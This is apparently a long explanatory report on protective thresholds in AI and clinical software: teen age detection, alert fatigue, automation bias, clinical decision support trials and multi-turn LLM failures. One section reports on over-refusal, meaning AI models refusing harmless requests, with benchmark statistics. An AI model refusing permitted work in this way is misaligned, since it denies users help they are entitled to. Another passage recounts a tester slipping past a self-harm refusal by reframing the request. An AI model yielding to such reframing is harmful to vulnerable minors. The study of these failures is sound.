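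This test cannot give a miss rate, because it covered only a few new accounts whose owners had claimed to be adults, and the testers were imitating teenagers. The system may also need more than a week of evidence. Fowler, who belongs to the institute that ran the test, replies that a week is a long time for a child to go without the protections. The result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated default. Either the system was confident that someone who kept claiming to be 13 was an adult, or such uncertainty does not reach the part of the system that makes the decision. Before the test, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had listed the detection of teens who give a false age among the things OpenAI had not made public.

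#### Adults who do not want to show their faces

Adults complained soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes subscribers who were put in the teen version, and users who objected to proving their age with a selfie or an ID. One Reddit user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie, but said they understood the purpose and wanted "a less invasive way." These anecdotes don't show how often the system misjudges adults.

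EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects more broadly to laws that require age checks, which it calls "new systems of surveillance, censorship, and exclusion," and would prefer a strong federal privacy law. ChatGPT's system infers age first and asks for documents only when someone wants to overturn the result, so most adults never show an ID. But inference also reduces privacy, since the company has to analyze how people use the product. According to the help page, people who do not want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona, where that option is available.

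Altman conceded that asking for ID is a privacy compromise for adults and called it "a worthy tradeoff." OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an estimate of age, never the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. Users can decline to verify and stay in the teen version.

This reply answers the fear that OpenAI will build a collection of faces, but a smaller problem remains. The threshold can be low because wrongly restricted adults have a quick way to lift the restriction, but that only helps adults who are willing to use it. For someone who won't send a stranger a photograph, the restriction is permanent. They might lose, in Altman's own example, help with writing a story that depicts a suicide, which he says ChatGPT should give to adults but refuse to teenagers.

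### Alerts that clinicians stop reading

In a hospital, the usual protective action is to interrupt the clinician with an alert that covers part of the screen and requires a response before work can continue. The alert's designers assume that the clinician will stop and read it, but most of the time the clinician has little reason to.

Suppose a condition affects 2% of patients, and software raises an alert for 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and 18 of them trigger an alert, but so do 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. Most alerts are false, even though the software is right about 90% of patients, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 49 to 1.

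Software in real use can raise many false alarms and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they studied, the program raised alerts for 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

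Clinicians dismiss many types of alert more often than they accept them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Overriding an alert is often correct, because the doctor already knows about the interaction or the patient has tolerated both drugs for years. In some of the studies, reviewers judged every override they examined appropriate, while in others they judged fewer than a third appropriate. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether clinicians are ignoring good advice or bad advice.

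Better evidence of harm comes from how people respond as alerts accumulate. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as a larger share of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from others, but we would expect this pattern if useless reminders make people less willing to read useful ones.

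The cost threshold ignores this effect, because it treats every decision as separate. Suppose that missing the condition is nine times as costly as interrupting a doctor for nothing. The threshold is 0.1, so an alert with a 15% chance of being right seems worthwhile. But an alert that nobody acts on prevents nothing. If clinicians act on only a share r of the alerts that are right, the threshold becomes

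p > C1 / (C1 + r · C2)

At r = 1 this is 0.1. At r = 0.2 it is 1/(1 + 1.8), or 0.36, and the same alert does more harm than good. The alert breaks even at r = 0.6. Each false alarm takes only a few seconds, but if enough of them push r below 0.6, the hospital would be better off without the alert.

This failure compounds, and records that count closed alerts as read can hide it. A designer who sees poor results may make the alerts louder or more frequent. If r is the problem, it would be better to show fewer alerts, especially fewer repeats.

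A system can also send too few alerts. ChatGPT can notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's when it detects signs of suicide risk, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI limits these notifications to a few high-risk situations, which should keep parents from learning to ignore them. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts on which testers explicitly described such crises for up to an hour, and no parent received a notification. Its weeks-long tests included 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource, and produced four notifications.

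OpenAI disputes the finding. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have ended "before activation of parental controls was complete." OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, and Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, stood by its interpretation. Four notifications for 792 prompts is also not a miss rate, since a parent does not need a separate message about every sentence. But the delay matters because the parent gets no sign that notifications for a new account are not working yet.

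ChatGPT made both errors in the same tests. The group's clinical advisers judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. The group suggests that a teenager who keeps seeing such referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one matters. On the 201 prompts that did warrant help, ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource only 74% of the time. Moving a threshold up or down would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. To reduce both, the system has to get better at distinguishing prompts that warrant help from those that don't.

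### The warfarin trial

If clinicians ignore alerts, designers can make them harder to ignore. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. At two academic medical centers in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a control group or to an alert that blocked nearly all orders for the two drugs together. They counted a response as successful if the clinician went 10 minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered the alert.

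| Group | Alerts | Drug not reordered within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Control | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

By this measure, the alert worked very well, but the trial ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group had delayed treatment, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. For a patient with a serious infection or a high risk of clots, a delay can be as dangerous as the drug interaction.

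The trial doesn't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused, because four delays are too few to estimate a rate and the main result was about prescriptions rather than bleeding. It does show that an alert's success at changing what doctors do is a poor measure of whether it helps patients. Reordering the drug would have counted as a failure even if the doctor had weighed the risk and planned to monitor the patient's blood closely, while giving up on a necessary treatment would have counted as a success.

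Blocking an order needs stronger evidence than showing a warning because a needless warning wastes only seconds, while a needless block can do more harm. If a needless block does half as much harm as a missed interaction, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third. The designers made the alert more forceful, which raised C1, the harm from a needless alert, so they also needed to be more certain that each doctor they blocked was making a mistake.

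A better way to override the block could have made the error recoverable. The doctor could give a reason, and the order would take effect at once, with a pharmacist reviewing it soon afterward. The doctor would still have to stop and think, but a needless block would last seconds. Doctors might come to type any reason that works, which would turn the hard stop back into an ordinary alert. The pharmacist's review would help with that, as would checking which reasons doctors give most often.

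Another option is to send every blocked order to a pharmacist, who must decide within a fixed time. If nobody answers, the system releases the order and flags the patient for blood tests. This protects better against careless overrides, but the patient has to wait, and the hospital needs a pharmacist on duty. For a drug that a patient needs within the hour, the first design seems safer. Under either design, the person who knows why the order makes sense needs a way to get past the block before the delay does harm. Similarly, an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor needs a way past its restrictions that doesn't require a selfie.

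### Refusing harmless requests

An assistant that refuses a request because it might be malicious is also acting protectively on a guess about its user. Nearly all requests that sound dangerous come from people with ordinary purposes, so the arithmetic is similar to that of hospital alerts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests about some subject is malicious, and an assistant refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Of every 100,000 requests, it rightly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 999, so more than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes.

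Early assistants often judged a user's intent by the words in the prompt. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, includes 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38% of them outright. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, tested models on a much larger set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Models that rejected more toxic prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. Much of the apparent difference in safety between those models came from where their threshold for refusing was set.

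Newer models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety tests, gave refusal rates below 0.5% for both. The rate depends heavily on the prompts, so a model can do very well on such a test and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about lethal doses.

Developers can also avoid a strict choice between answering and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of judging the user's intent and then either complying fully or refusing. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical might get an explanation of how to store it but no recipe. A wrong guess about intent then does less harm, because a harmless user still gets some help and a malicious one gets less than full compliance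 would give. The company reported that the method made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe. An assistant can also ask what the person is trying to do, though some people will lie.

A user who is wrongly refused can usually get past the refusal by rephrasing the request or explaining its purpose, which takes seconds and requires no ID. But a user who is rightly refused can try the same thing. In 2026, a Common Sense Media tester writing as a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm asked for help with hurting herself and was refused. She then presented the request as a school project, and after that as a question about sharpening kitchen knives. It would be a mistake to refuse a cook who asked the knife question, and an assistant can tell the cook from the 13-year-old only if it considers the earlier messages.

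## Whether a clinician catches the system's mistakes

Clinicians can dismiss a good alert, but they can also follow bad advice. Hospitals and developers often consider a system safe because a clinician makes the final decision. This assumes that the clinician will notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### What a second check is worth

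If a system is wrong in a share e of cases and the clinician misses a share m of those errors, errors get through in e · m of all cases. If the system errs 10% of the time and a clinician who judges independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. If seeing the system's advice leads the clinician to miss half of the errors, that rises to 5%, with no change in the system's accuracy or the clinician's skill.

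A high m doesn't prove overreliance, because some cases are hard for everyone. A tumor too faint for the software may also be too faint for a radiologist. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to compare how often readers misjudge the cases the software got wrong, with and without its advice.

Clinicians can also reject advice that was right. If they do so in a share o of the cases where the system is right, the total error rate is

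e · m + (1 − e) · o

If the system errs 10% of the time and the clinician corrects half of its mistakes, the clinician improves on the system only if they overrule fewer than 5.6% of its correct predictions. If the system errs 2% of the time, that limit falls to about 1%. As systems become more accurate, clinicians have to be more selective about overruling them.

### Mammograms with the wrong answer attached

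*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

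The last column below combines the results for right and wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct across all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists scored barely higher than the supposed AI, and the others would have scored higher by copying it. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a summary by RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, stresses that wrong advice could impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

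The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens at work. The experiment's system was wrong 30% of the time, which is far worse than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The table also compares right suggestions only with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the examinations and raised a false alarm in another 14. Without the prompts, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% when using them.

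In the terms used above, m rose from 29% to 61%. If a system missed 10% of cancers, readers like these would also miss 6.1% of all cancers when using it, compared with 2.9% when reading independently. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less closely at images in which the AI had missed a cancer. With no wrong statement to question, they apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the image was clear.

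False alarms may be easier to reject, at least for experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible because an expert can look at the marked spot and recognize a normal artery.

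Radiologists who are vulnerable to AI errors can still do better with AI overall if the errors are rare enough. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that the reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

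If radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI had not marked them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The trial found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of such harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### When the advice is a diagnosis

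A language model usually offers a conclusion instead of marking a spot on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted the recommendations.

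Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so if the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the gap in the flawed cases was about 28 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for the first group and 76.1% for the second.

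The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have taken the course. Because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse flawed advice is than none. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI.

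Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

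Sánchez suggests that both failures have the same cause. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Physicians who cannot easily tell good advice from bad will follow some bad advice and reject some that is good. This is a plausible reading of the evidence, though Sánchez presents it as an untested hypothesis.

So far, explaining an AI's advice has done little to help clinicians check it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested deliberately biased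 models and found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm these models did to clinicians' accuracy.

These explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction. They can make a prediction more persuasive without making it easier to tell whether it is right. So even if a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, as US law requires of some unregulated software, they may still be unable to catch its errors.

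### AI Consult in Kenya

The system can also check a decision the clinician has already made. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said the child would have gone home if a tool called AI Consult had not helped her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis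 or the medications, the model reviews the record so far and returns a color:

- Green means no concerns, and a checkmark appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

Penda reserved interruptions for problems that were likely or severe, so that clinicians would not learn to ignore them. In early tests the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient. Penda also added the green checkmark later, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

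The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows their results for the main study period. The last two columns give approximate rates calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool |
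|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 50% |

These are worthwhile gains, though most of the errors remained. The median visit also took 16.4 minutes with the tool, compared with 13.0 without. The raters judged written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

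#### Getting clinicians to respond

The warnings did little at first. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning still unresolved. At the start, this share was 35–40% among clinicians who saw the warnings and about the same among those for whom the tool ran silently in the background. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the rest.

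One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. These were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A review of 12 safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings gives a worse score to someone who correctly rejects a bad warning. Penda had good reason to think most of the warnings were sound, but pressure to resolve them could also make clinicians more likely to follow the ones that were wrong.

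#### What happened to patients

The 2025 study did not show that the tool helped patients recover. In follow-up calls eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who received inappropriate medications were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the drugs they expected. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

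A more reliable test of patient outcomes came in June 2026, in which experts judged whether treatment had failed and only about 1% of patients were lost to follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analyzed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

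After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the controls. The adjusted result was not statistically significant and was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could not rule out a small one. Detecting a modest change in hospitalizations or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

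An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. In these clinics, failing to use good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance. The trial found better notes and treatment plans, but these did not lead to a clear benefit for patients, perhaps partly because the trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to respond.

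However, clinicians did not always separate good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that a risk in the clinician's first notes had been fully removed in 8% of encounters. It also reported an imbalance in how clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial output, and called for local guardrails.

### Whether the check weakens over time

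A clinician who checks a system's work needs the skill to do the work unaided, and using the system may erode that skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor watches. In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

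Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, some in the three months before the centers introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a relative drop of about a fifth. If a reader who catches 90% of a system's errors lost a fifth of that ability, they would catch 72%. With a system that errs in 10% of cases, the share of cases with an uncaught error would then rise from 1% to 2.8%.

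In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between periods, or detection may have been falling anyway.

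| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last period, though, and the study could have missed a modest effect.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills, but less so about their ability to catch the system's errors, since they have to do that while still using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they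 may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

Using a system might even make clinicians better at catching its mistakes. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw its warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a warning. Testing them on new patients with the tool switched off would help distinguish these explanations.

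### Ways to strengthen the check

One proposed remedy is for clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the advice. This should bring m closer to its independent value, because the clinician will notice any disagreement and have to resolve it. It could also raise o if clinicians become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

In a review, Sánchez recommends that clinicians list possible diagnoses before consulting a system, but treats the effect on diagnosis as not yet evaluated. The review excluded preprints, so it may have missed relevant trials. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, 50 physicians proposed a plan and then used an AI system. The researchers randomly varied the patient's race and sex, but not whether physicians saw the advice before or after proposing a plan, so the experiment can't show whether committing to a plan first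 protects against the system's mistakes.

AI Consult comes close to this remedy because it responds only after the clinician has written something. Its trials compared it with no tool, so they also don't isolate the value of having the clinician write first. Penda learned that feedback can come too late. It first considered running the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians should therefore record their judgment before telling the patient.

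A second remedy is to show how uncertain the system is, so that clinicians can focus on the advice most likely to be wrong. This works only if the displayed uncertainty matches the real error rate. AI Consult's colors rate the clinician's work, not the model's confidence in its own advice, but the 2025 study shows how to test such a signal. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended in red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green. The colors were informative, although a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would have been wrong about a fifth of the time. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the color was almost no guide to whether the clinician had made a mistake. The study did not test whether clinicians did better with the colors than with the same advice in plain text.

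The third option is to withhold advice in cases where the system is weak. Suppose that a system errs in 5% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, that a fifth of cases are unusual, and that clinicians miss half of its errors. The system's overall error rate is 10%, so if it always gives advice, the final decision is wrong in 5% of all cases. Now suppose that it gives no advice in unusual cases and that clinicians working alone get 10% of those wrong. The final decision is then wrong in 4% of all cases, with 2% from routine cases and 2% from unusual ones. Withholding advice helps whenever the clinician's own error rate in such cases is below e · m, which here is 30% × 50% = 15%. This calculation ignores good advice that clinicians reject.

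A hospital can estimate these quantities before it turns the advice on by running the system silently, as Penda did for its comparison group. Given the results for test ordering, Penda might start there. But the hospital would also need to know how well its clinicians do alone in the cases where it plans to withhold advice. The experiments above did not test such a policy.

Clinicians also need to distinguish withheld advice from an all-clear. The breast-screening readers searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing, and they would probably do the same if it marked nothing because it could not assess the image. If the system displayed a message that it had not assessed the image, they would at least know that the image had not already been checked.

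## Whether a wrong assumption survives the conversation

A language model assistant's earlier answers can mislead the assistant itself, much as an AI's diagnosis can mislead a clinician who sees it before forming her own.

Before each reply, the assistant reads the conversation so far, including its own messages. A wrong guess in an early reply about what the user wants is therefore part of the text that shapes every later reply. The transcript shows who wrote each message but does not mark which statements were guesses, so the assistant can later treat its own assumption as a settled part of the task.

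### The snowball problem

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its experiments with a school arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he take to have 60? Eight melt per hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Now suppose the user reveals these facts one message at a time, and the assistant answers immediately, guessing whatever it hasn't been told. The guesses below are invented.

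| What the user has revealed | What the assistant guesses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Jay needs 40 and makes 40 an hour | 1 hour |
| Jay makes 20 an hour | He needs 40 | 2 hours |
| He needs 60 | None melt | 3 hours |
| 2 melt every 15 minutes | Nothing | 5 hours |

An assistant reaches 5 hours at the end if it works the problem out afresh. If it patches its previous answer instead, it may reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. This answer uses every fact the user supplied, but it still assumes that nothing melts during the last 72 minutes.

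### Fifteen models and 200,000 conversations

Laban and colleagues used a language model to split 600 instructions, covering six tasks, into pieces like these, then checked the pieces by hand. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation, such as the answer to a question the assistant had just asked. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran every instruction ten times in each condition, simulating more than 200,000 conversations in total.

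The table averages the published scores across models. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full instruction at once | One piece per turn | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 51 | 30% |
| Database queries | 88 | 36 | 59% |
| Calls to other software ("actions") | 90 | 51 | 44% |
| Elementary math | 87 | 60 | 31% |
| Descriptions of tables | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 14 | 36% |

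The relative losses average 39%, the paper's headline figure. Laban and colleagues also describe the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which seems to contradict the headline because a drop of 25 percentage points is only 28% of the starting score. The 39% averages each task's loss relative to its own starting score, however low, so losing 8 points on summaries counts for more than losing 27 on math. The average fall in the table is 26 points, close to the reported 25, but from 66 to 39 rather than from 90 to 65. A starting score of about 90 fits only the database, actions and math tasks, three of the six.

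The split lost little information, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message. Having several turns was not enough to lower performance either. In a translation task where each turn added two sentences, two models did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. Earlier translations stay correct when new sentences arrive, whereas the whole answer to the snowball problem changes once the model learns that snowballs melt.

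Laban and colleagues distinguished lost aptitude from lost reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten attempts at the same instruction, which is roughly its best score. They defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the best score minus the worst. A model that averages 60% might be limited by aptitude, solving the same six tasks out of ten every time, or by unreliability, solving each task on six attempts out of ten.

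Revealing the instructions in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst conversations about the same instruction then differed by about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Turning down the randomness in GPT-4o's replies reduced its unreliability to 2.8 points on full instructions, but left it at around 30 points when the instructions came in pieces.

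On the code and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Differences in problem difficulty or model strength may explain part of this gap, since the researchers did not control when a model answered. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from full instructions, which suggests that models kept adding to their old answers.

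The scoring did not exaggerate the loss. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper that they scored each conversation by its best answer at any turn, so a model had several chances when the instruction came in pieces and only one when it came whole.

### What has changed with newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

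Results from other 2026 tests are less consistent. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's average on four of the tasks fell from about 91% to 48.5%. The average for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from about 95% to 61%. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a September 2026 study of systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

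A model's score also depends on how the simulated user behaves. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% on the math problems with the usual cooperative user. The score fell to 56.2% after a search for ways to make the user harder to work with while keeping the task solvable. The same kind of search lowered GLM-5.2's math score by only 0.8 points. None of these tests includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, but they show that the weakness has lasted well beyond the original 15 models and varies a great deal between systems.

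### Misread users or misleading transcripts

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that models lose ability or reliability in conversation. They separate the task into working out what the user intends and carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a response, and the sum runs over every possible intent I. P(R | I) is the probability of the response given the intent, and P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intent given the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the problem lies in P(I | C). People express themselves in different ways, but models learn to interpret an average user. Guessing early also makes sense for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and penalizes evasive ones.

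They also point out that the simulated users did not correct the assistant's mistakes. A real person who read "3 hours" might object that snowballs melt. The simulated users supplied the next fact instead, and models often took this as acceptance of their earlier assumptions.

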